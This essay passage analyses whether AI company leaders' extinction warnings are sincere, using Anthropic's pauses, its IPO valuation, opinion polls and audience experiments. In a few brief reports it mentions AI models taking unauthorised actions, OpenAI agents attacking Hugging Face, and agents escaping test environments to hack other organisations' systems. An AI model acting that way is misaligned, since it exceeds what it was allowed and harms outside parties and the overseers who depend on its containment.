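When Anthropic announced its pause on releases, the pause had cost it little, because it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier. The pause was meant to allow time for better filters against misuse. Even a company that was not worried about catastrophe would have wanted better filters after June's dispute with the government over Fable 5's safeguards.

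The 14-day wait costs little per model but would apply to each new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, during the wait. The table gives the modelled effects if companies waited after every new model. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

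| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so he evidently thinks a 14-day wait is too short. He is willing to accept a short wait alone, but a longer one only if his rivals must wait too. A frightened leader in a race might reason that way, and so might one who stops acting on his fear when doing so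 becomes expensive. Still, the wait affects Anthropic's main business. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

Announcing the delay after the share sale made it a weaker signal. If the news had lowered the sale price by 1%, Anthropic would have received about $800 million less. Waiting avoided that risk, although the share price rose when the news came out. A decision to delay made before 19 November would have belonged in the prospectus if it was important to buyers. If the company had already decided by then, and its lawyers left the delay out because they thought six weeks too minor to matter, the delay can hardly have been a great sacrifice.

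### Earlier sacrifices

Anthropic had also paused some training before the sale. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one where Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Investors could take that pause into account before they bought shares. But almost any company would stop to investigate after such an incident, and another leading lab had already disclosed a similar pause, so the pause is weak evidence that Amodei fears extinction.

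A promise that binds a company in advance is a stronger signal than a delay it can end whenever it likes. Anthropic once had such a promise, but PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company abandoned it, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In November Anthropic still delayed a model on its own, which suggests that it does not find this argument decisive when the pause is short.

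Anthropic's most expensive stand was its refusal to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. The two sides were still in court that autumn. Although the dispute was not about extinction, it is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will lose business over a principle, which makes it somewhat more believable that they would do so over catastrophe.

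Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that means giving something up and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes dictate what it does. The training delay will be better evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings if the company extends it in January. By then its rivals may have released stronger models and its new shareholders will be asking about growth, so a company that did not believe its warnings would have strong reasons to start training on schedule.

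## Experiments on how audiences respond to warnings

Each version of the hype explanation depends on warnings changing what people think, or at least on leaders expecting them to. The distraction version requires warnings to make present harms seem less important, and the sales version requires them to make AI seem more impressive without putting buyers off. Researchers can test such claims by randomly choosing who sees a warning and who doesn't, then asking everyone the same questions. They have tested the distraction claim more directly than the sales claim.

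### Does reading about extinction crowd out present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing style the same across groups.

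Participants then rated catastrophic risks and present harms on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they also calculated p-values adjusted for the number of tests. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

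| What participants rated | Study and scale | Difference in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
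| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven figures for present harms are positive, whereas they should be negative if talk of extinction distracted readers from those harms. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in how much people thought present harms would matter, narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The fall did not recur in the larger third study, whose result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. In every group of that study, people also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

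This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make readers care less about bias or misinformation, but it doesn't cover everything critics mean by distraction. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate them all highly, whereas an editor has to choose which stories fit on the front page. If a story about extinction replaces one about biased hiring software, the relevant comparison is between people who read one story and people who read the other, rather than people who read nothing. Participants also saw the headlines only once and answered immediately, so the experiments can't show the effect of several years of such coverage.

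### Public concern and lawmakers' agendas

The complaint, as Bristow and colleagues describe it, is that talk of extinction distracts regulators, academics and funders. These people may not have the same priorities as survey respondents. A member of parliament could also be just as worried about discrimination as before and still spend the year on a bill about superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues split this part of the argument into two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy debates, and leads companies to steer discussion towards the future and politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. The researchers doubt most of the first premise, and they argue that the second could fail even if the first were true, because the total amount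 of attention is not always fixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They cite evidence that Google searches about AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it had held steady or grown.

They concede that removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction, so a regulator with a small staff may have to choose between the two. They also accept that the British government's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, and compare it to climate summits that concentrate on warming instead of air pollution.

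The two studies complement each other, since voters' concerns are one influence on lawmakers, and Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of extinction did not reduce concern about present harms. Legislatures have passed some laws on those harms, so talk of extinction did not stop all such work. But there is no control group of legislatures, so nobody can observe how many more of these laws would have passed if extinction had never come up.

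### Does danger make AI look like a better product?

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This gives critics some support, because the sales version of the hype argument starts with people coming to see the technology as powerful. But believing that AI could wipe out humanity is different from believing that it can write a contract or answer customers' complaints, which is what matters to a buyer. In their second study, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants how powerful AI seemed and how they felt about it, which is more relevant to the sales version. The article focuses on distraction, but the data are public, so critics could analyze those answers.

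Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) suggests that the effect of warnings depends on the audience. Talk of danger reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely, which helps them raise money but frightens consumers.

An experiment on industrial robots that work beside people suggests how consumers might weigh risks and benefits. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) compared people who saw positive media coverage of the robots with those who saw negative coverage. In both groups, people valued the robots less if they saw more risk and more if they saw more benefit. The coefficients were about −0.52 for risk and 0.45 for benefit after positive coverage. Both effects were stronger after negative coverage, at about −0.69 and 0.63, and risk also weakened the effect of benefit, so people who thought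 the robots unsafe valued them less even when they saw substantial benefits.

These figures can be used to do a rough calculation. Suppose a warning makes somebody see one unit more risk and, because the machine now seems so powerful, one unit more benefit. After negative coverage, the change in value would be

−0.69 + 0.63 = −0.06

before counting the interaction between risk and benefit, which would lower it further. So the warning would have to raise perceived benefit by more than it raised perceived risk to do the seller any good. The coefficients describe how people's ratings go together, not what a warning would do to them, and a factory robot is a much smaller danger than extinction.

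Warnings may not make AI seem more beneficial. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey covering many possible uses and effects of AI, found that people who saw more risk in it tended to see less benefit. It also found that perceived benefits influenced overall opinion more than perceived risks did, which suggests that a company selling AI would do better to talk about benefits directly. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people worldwide who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products make them nervous rose to 52%. Fear and enthusiasm can therefore grow at the same time, although greater use of the products could explain both.

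How companies describe AI can change what people think it is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found such an effect for a friendly description, and a follow-up with 604 people nine months later tested how reliable the effect was. But describing AI as a companion is very different from warning that it may kill everyone. To test properly whether warnings help sell AI, researchers would show business buyers or investors the same product with and without its maker's warning, then ask what they would pay for it.

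### Admitting a fault

Advertisers sometimes admit a fault in the hope that people will believe their other claims. Marketing researchers call this two-sided advertising. The Canadian cough syrup Buckley's used the slogan "It tastes awful. And it works." The admission makes the company seem honest and suggests that anything so unpleasant must be strong. Critics think warnings about AI work the same way, because admitting that a product is dangerous makes the company seem honest and the product seem powerful.

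The comparison works only up to a point, because the bad taste of cough syrup lasts a few seconds and the cure is worth it, while no saving on office work would compensate a customer for extinction. An admission also earns trust only if it seems to hurt the seller, so listeners who already regard warnings of catastrophe as a boast won't give the company credit for candour.

Customers can avoid the taste of the syrup by not buying it, but refusing to buy AI leaves them in just as much danger from it. This difference helps the seller, because a company could believe every word of the warning and still sign the contract. The same difference may explain why people who are uneasy about AI go on using it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in a February 2026 survey that about half of American adults used chatbots, although more adults expected AI to affect them negatively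 than positively.

Two-sided advertising, in which a seller admits a fault in the product, probably suits small faults better than warnings of the end of the world. For example, a lab could admit that its model makes mistakes and then sell a tool for catching them. Arthur Mensch of Mistral already sells AI in roughly this way.

### Whom Americans believed in 2026

Polls can't isolate the effect of a warning, because people also react to the news and to the products themselves, but they can show whether people think the warnings are marketing. In September 2026, soon after Amodei's call for a slowdown, a Politico poll of more than 2,000 American adults found that 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could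 destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could.

The poll doesn't quite support Landymore's conclusion that the public largely believes what the leaders say. People who didn't choose "marketing stunt" may have suspected another motive or had no opinion, and people can fear AI without getting the idea from its makers.

Americans have very little trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% had "not so much" trust in them or none at all, and only 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least 47% of Americans must therefore share the leaders' concern and also distrust them.

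In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) had found something similar about Musk. It quoted his claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked respondents about their trust in him. The warning resonated with many of them, but most did not trust him to manage the risk. Everyone apparently read the quotation first, so the poll can't show whether it made them trust him more or less. Showing it to only a random half of the sample would have tested that.

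Fear of extinction also has little effect on what voters care about. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. About 2% did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else.

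Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for groups that campaign on AI, tested messages and reached a compatible conclusion. They argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. This counts against the regulation version, since a leader who wanted voters to demand new rules would do better to talk about unemployment. It fits the distraction version better, since extinction would be about the best subject for an executive who wanted to sound responsible without provoking much of a public response.

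Still, the public favours rules when pollsters ask. Quinnipiac University found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

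The leaders may have created little of this opinion. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could hear the same executives throughout. If the warnings were the main cause, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless they had stopped listening. Quinnipiac University also found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, although the warnings had grown much louder.

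### From an effect to a motive

Suppose a future experiment found that warnings doubled what investors would pay for shares in a lab. This would show that Amodei could benefit from warning people, but not that he warns them for that reason. Participants would respond the same way whether or not he was sincere, so the result would not be evidence about his motive. Finding no effect would not rule out a financial motive either, because executives often pay for advertising that doesn't work.

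Whether a warning is evidence of sincerity or exaggeration depends on how the leader expects it to affect buyers. Suppose a sincere leader would warn with 60% probability whatever the commercial consequences. An exaggerator who thought warnings attracted buyers might warn with 90% probability, so a warning would favour exaggeration by 1.5 to 1. An exaggerator who thought they drove buyers away might warn with only 20% probability, so a warning would favour sincerity by 3 to 1. Experiments and polls therefore help reveal leaders' motives only if the leaders have seen or guessed the results.

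A lab's own market research would be much better evidence. If a company had tested several messages on investors, found that warnings of catastrophe worked best and then told its chief executive to give such warnings, it would be clear that the company intended them to have that effect. The closest thing in the published record is the draft opening of OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement, which was meant to attract recruits and left out extinction.

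## Whether the warnings have helped or hurt the companies

No lab has published market research of that kind, but investors, customers, recruits and governments have had time to respond to the warnings. Their responses are easier to observe than to explain, because a lab that warns of catastrophe may also launch a model, publish its accounts or fight a lawsuit in the same month.

These audiences may also be responding to different messages. Anthropic has a reputation for safety, which suggests that its products behave well, but it also warns that such products may one day cause human extinction. A bank that buys its models because they seem reliable was not necessarily persuaded by those warnings.

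### Investors before the share sale

In the first half of 2026, when Amodei was writing about catastrophe and Altman was mostly reassuring people, investors were keener on Anthropic than on OpenAI. Employees and early backers can sometimes sell their shares privately before a company lists on a stock exchange. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that these private trades valued OpenAI at about $880 billion, only 3% above its valuation in the last funding round. Anthropic's implied value reached $1 trillion, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic*. By July it was $1.2 trillion, though Quartz (2026) noted that few sales went through because hardly anyone wanted to sell. In early September, a buyer needed at least $25 million to buy into Anthropic but only about $1 million to buy into OpenAI, according to Garfinkle's (2026) *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*.

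Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from about $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year. The Next Web attributes the rise mainly to businesses adopting the company's programming tool, Claude Code, and related products. That growth gave investors good reason to want the shares whether or not they had read Amodei's warnings, so their interest doesn't prove that fear sells shares.

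The warnings of September 2026 are a better test, because investors were by then discussing a price for Anthropic's public share sale. In August they expected a valuation of around $2 trillion (杨, *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*, drawing on CNBC reporting). Anthropic was still pursuing that figure two days after Amodei's essay (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). The valuation under discussion fell to $1.3 trillion during the autumn (*Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion as Major Investors Balk*, 2026), and the final target was around $1 trillion (Sorace, 2026, *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*).

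| Date in 2026 | Valuation under discussion | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| August | About $2 trillion | First meetings with investors |
| 14 September | $2 trillion | Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay |
| Early October | $2 trillion | Nearly a month of public alarm |
| Early November | $1.4 to $1.5 trillion | A briefing for investors on the company's finances |
| 6 November | $1.2 to $1.3 trillion | The Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% in a day |
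| 10 November | At most $1.02 trillion | Wall Street was reassessing the cost of AI |

Anthropic's expected valuation held steady through the month of warnings and fell only after investors had seen the accounts and the market had dropped. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reports that they wanted a lower price because of the sell-off in technology shares, Anthropic's losses, its large commitments to partners and slower growth in recent months. The "backlash" in the headline refers partly to ballot measures to limit data centres, and nobody in the story objects to talk of extinction. In August, investors had repeatedly asked Anthropic's finance chief about competition, cheap open models and delays in building data centres.

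Other companies' troubles also made investors nervous. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 15.5% on 14 October because investors feared it could not borrow cheaply enough to keep growing. According to ABC News' *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (2026), investors were also worried by higher borrowing costs, the sudden departure of Nvidia's Jensen Huang (who later returned) and newly elected Democrats' promises to crack down on the industry.

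So the September warnings had no obvious effect on Anthropic's price in either direction. But these valuations are rounded figures that people leaked to reporters, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed, even though a 5% change in a $2 trillion company is $100 billion.

### The day of the training delay

Anthropic's shares, sold at $83 each, closed at just over $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading, although American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced the training delay and the shares jumped. This looks like direct evidence that investors reward caution, or at least the appearance of it.

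Economists test such claims with an event study. They first work out how a share normally moves with the market, using a period before the event. They then subtract the movement they would have expected on the day from the one that occurred:

**abnormal return = actual return − return the market predicts**

If a share usually rises 2% when the market rises 1%, but rises 5% on the day of the event while the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 3%. Economists usually estimate the normal relationship from a hundred or more days of trading. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, so the table uses two assumptions about the relationship instead. The closing figures come from two EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) and *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

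| | Friday 27 November | Monday 30 November (essay published) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shares | +10.98% | +15.86% |
| Nasdaq Composite index | +2.31% | +1.45% |
| Abnormal return if Anthropic moves as much as the index | +8.67% | +14.41% |
| Abnormal return if Anthropic moves twice as much | +6.36% | +12.96% |

Monday's abnormal return is large on either assumption, but so is Friday's, before Amodei had published anything. According to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), the shares had touched $73.85 the week before, and Monday was their third rise in a row. On 2 December the shares rose 6.1% during the day, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic (ANT) Climbs 6.1% Intraday With No Company News to Explain It* (2026) found no reason for the rise.

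A careful study would compare Monday's abnormal return with the share's usual unexplained daily movements. If those movements have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, a move of at least 14.41 points in either direction would happen by chance on about one day in 25. If the standard deviation is 4 points, it would hardly ever happen by chance. Six days of trading are too few to tell which figure is closer.

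Even if the rise in Anthropic's shares wasn't due to chance, the essay may not have caused it. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a Korean market report, lists several other events that day. Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in a form of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose by 8% to 12%. Alphabet, which competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it, rose 7.4%. Some investors were probably also looking for a bargain, since Anthropic's shares had recently been selling for less than $83.

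Besides the delay, Amodei used the essay to announce staff transfers and a waiting period and to propose new laws. The Associated Press reported that he also said no incident had prompted the delay, so shareholders who had heard the weekend's rumours about encryption may simply have been relieved.

An event study measures only the combined effect of these causes. The delay added all 14 points if the encryption news and the bargain hunting added nothing, but it took away more than 5 if together they added 20.

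The timing of the rise helps a little in identifying its cause. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan, and the remaining rise of roughly 8% came later. Investors could read the essay before the market opened, so much of their reaction to it had probably happened by then. But the encryption rumours had also been circulating all weekend.

The size of the gain is another reason for doubt. Anthropic's market value rose by $190 billion that day, about $172 billion more than if it had risen in line with the index. The delay would cost the company about $775 million, based on the rough figures used earlier for lost sales. Investors are unlikely to have valued six weeks of extra safety work at more than 200 times its cost. They may have taken the essay as a sign that Anthropic had a remarkable model coming, as the sales version of the hype explanation would predict,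 or they may have bought for some other reason.

Anthropic's shares did not fall on Monday, the first time shareholders could have punished the company for slowing down, which makes it less likely that investors strongly disliked the delay. Before the listing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* had suggested that analysts might judge Anthropic slow and "too safe" if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot. No rival had just overtaken Anthropic, so Monday's trading did not test that scenario.

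Researchers could learn more by averaging over many announcements, because the unrelated news would differ each time and mostly cancel out. If the standard deviation on any one day is 7 points, the average of 25 separate events would have a standard deviation of 7 ÷ √25 = 1.4 points. Anthropic has not been public long enough to provide that many events. Researchers could also study companies that were already listed. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX all traded on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's earlier essay. Their abnormal returns would show how investors thought a slowdown would affect the industry, although President Trump attacked the idea that same day.

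The publication of Anthropic's prospectus is a poor event for such a study. American indexes edged up on 26 October, according to CNA's *Wall St rises as Anthropic's IPO filing sharpens focus on AI trade* (2026), but the press had reported the prospectus's sentence about existential risks four weeks earlier, and prices respond to new information.

### Customers

Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Its leaders were warning of catastrophe throughout that time, so the warnings can't have frightened away very many customers. It is harder to say whether they attracted any. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. The analysts whom Pulse 2.0 cites credit Claude Code. Both explanations come from outsiders, not from surveys of buyers, but in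 both, companies bought Anthropic's products because they were useful.

Growth then seems to have slowed. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, barely more than the $65 billion annualized rate that Anthropic had reported at the end of July (though companies calculate annualized revenue differently). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a more likely cause than the September warnings, which fell in the same quarter. Astra came out on 3 September and soon won a larger share of business spending than Claude Fable. Customers afraid of AI would not have moved to OpenAI, whose agents had just attacked Hugging Face and whose chief executive was also calling for a slowdown.

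A reputation for safety probably helps with some customers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook says that safety is central to Anthropic's brand and that the company has to keep customers' trust, particularly in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. But he regards rogue AI as an operational risk rather than a science-fiction one. An agent with access to real systems can do more damage as it gains autonomy, which could lead to lawsuits, higher security costs or lost trust. He also advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards delay products or limit what Anthropic can earn from its best models. Operational risks like these would give a hospital a reason to choose a careful supplier even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

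Fear can help to sell protection. On 30 November the chief executive of Rubrik, a data backup and recovery company, told investors that AI agents were "capable of going rogue" and that this was why more businesses were choosing his company. 24/7 Wall St. reported that Rubrik had beaten forecasts and raised its own, although its shares slipped afterwards. Altman's joke about selling bomb shelters fits Rubrik better than it fits a company selling a chatbot. It applies to Anthropic mainly when the company sells Mythos to people who need to defend their software, and the danger Anthropic advertises to them is hacking.

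According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The dispute did not arise from a warning about extinction.

### Recruits and employees

Warnings could benefit a lab by attracting talented people who fear AI, even if every customer ignored the warnings. Anthropic employs many such people, and some have said they came because of the danger. But by 2026 they also had a large financial reason to stay. That spring, Anthropic let employees sell up to $6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $350 billion, and many declined to sell, according to *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T* (Smalera, 2026). About a month later, private trading valued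 the company at $1 trillion, so shares an employee could have sold for $1 million were worth nearly $3 million.

Low staff turnover is poor evidence that the warnings inspire loyalty, because employees would have held on to their shares whether they believed in Anthropic's mission or expected the price to rise. Garfinkle mentions Amodei's concern that people who work in AI are putting money before the mission.

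The warnings have also brought Anthropic trouble from people who take them seriously. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before its listing, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit whose extinction statement Amodei signed in 2023, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September, spoke to them.

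Warning about extinction hurts a lab in a way that a cynical executive might not have foreseen. A lab that attracts people by telling them AI may kill everyone will employ people who expect it to act accordingly. These employees know a lot about how the lab works, and journalists listen to them when they leave. But because labs compete for staff, the lab may still have gained more good researchers than it lost. Its own records could help settle this if they show whether applicants who mention catastrophe are more likely to accept an offer, and whether they stay longer once they are free to sell their shares.

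### Governments

Anthropic's most damaging conflict with a government is over its refusal to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Department of War responded in February 2026 by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

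The dispute doesn't show that Anthropic's warnings have hurt the company, though people sometimes cite it as proof. A company could have refused or accepted the same contract terms whether or not it talked about extinction. The warnings and the dispute are connected at most through Anthropic's general wish to limit what people do with AI. The dispute also doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's business very badly, since the company's revenue more than tripled in the quarter when the dispute began.

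Anthropic's prospectus gives better evidence that speaking out can hurt a company politically. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes Anthropic telling investors that its public positions, advocacy and executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". The company thought it might face investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment over government contracts and employees' visas, but it expected to keep speaking out.

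Most of this shows only what could happen, but the words "have attracted" describe something that had already happened. Trump had called the idea of pacing the frontier a "sick conspiracy" two days after Amodei proposed it, and that month he also mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel". His hostility, unlike the Pentagon's, was partly a response to a warning about catastrophe. It is less clear that his insults have cost Anthropic any money beyond its losses from the Pentagon dispute.

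Regulators have treated Anthropic, which warned of the dangers, much the same as OpenAI, which was more reassuring. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

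Both companies had incidents, which explain the regulators' actions more simply than a wish to punish companies for frightening the public. If that were the motive, OpenAI should have fared better, since Altman had spent almost three years playing the danger down. A company's promises may still make an investigation worse for it. The commission can act against deceptive business practices, so investigators can compare the safeguards a lab advertised with what happened. A lab that warned about extinction but made no claims about its own safety would not face this risk.

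The prospectus also mentions that deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw scrutiny from competition authorities, and that export controls like the order that briefly stopped sales of Fable 5 in June might return. Neither risk has much to do with Amodei's warnings about extinction. Anthropic has become one of the largest companies in the world, and governments investigate large companies regardless of their chief executives' views.

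### Gains to one company and losses to the industry

Critics who say that warnings sell AI and executives who complain that they frighten customers away could both be right. Suppose, for illustration, that businesses spend $100 billion a year on AI models and one lab has 30% of the market, or $30 billion. Its leader's warnings put some buyers off AI altogether, which shrinks the market to $95 billion. But they also make the lab look more responsible than its competitors, which raises its share to 33%, or about $31.4 billion.

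| | The lab that warns | All its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody warns | $30 billion | $70 billion |
| One lab warns | $31.35 billion | $63.65 billion |
| Every lab warns equally | $28.5 billion | $66.5 billion |

The first lab gains $1.35 billion and its rivals lose $6.35 billion. If the rivals copy the warning, no lab looks more responsible than another, so market shares return to where they were. Every lab is then worse off than if they had all kept quiet (assuming the extra warnings frighten nobody else away). Someone who sells to the whole industry, as Jensen Huang does, would lose in both cases.

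On these numbers, Anthropic could be profiting from the warnings despite Huang's hostility to them and the general public backlash. A lab would share that backlash with its rivals but keep any credit for candour to itself. The example depends on the lab gaining more from its increased share than it loses from the smaller market. If its share rose only to 31%, warning would reduce its revenue to $29.45 billion. Nobody has measured either effect, and doing so would be difficult because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind all called for slower development on the same day in September 2026.

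### Why results are a poor guide to motives

Even if the warnings had made Anthropic richer, critics would still have to show that Amodei expected the gain and would have kept quiet without it. An executive can gain a reputation by accident, later benefit from it, and may not know how much it influences him. If the warnings had hurt the company, that would not rule out a profit motive either, because an executive might have expected fear to attract investors and instead faced subpoenas and protests.

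How leaders act after they learn how the warnings affected business is more informative. A leader who warned only for profit should stop once the warnings were clearly losing money, while one who believed them might well continue. Anthropic told investors in October that it expected to keep speaking out despite the political risk, and Amodei published another warning in November. This would be good evidence of sincerity if the warnings were plainly bad for business, but a leader could reasonably conclude from Anthropic's revenue and share price in 2026 that they were doing the company no harm.
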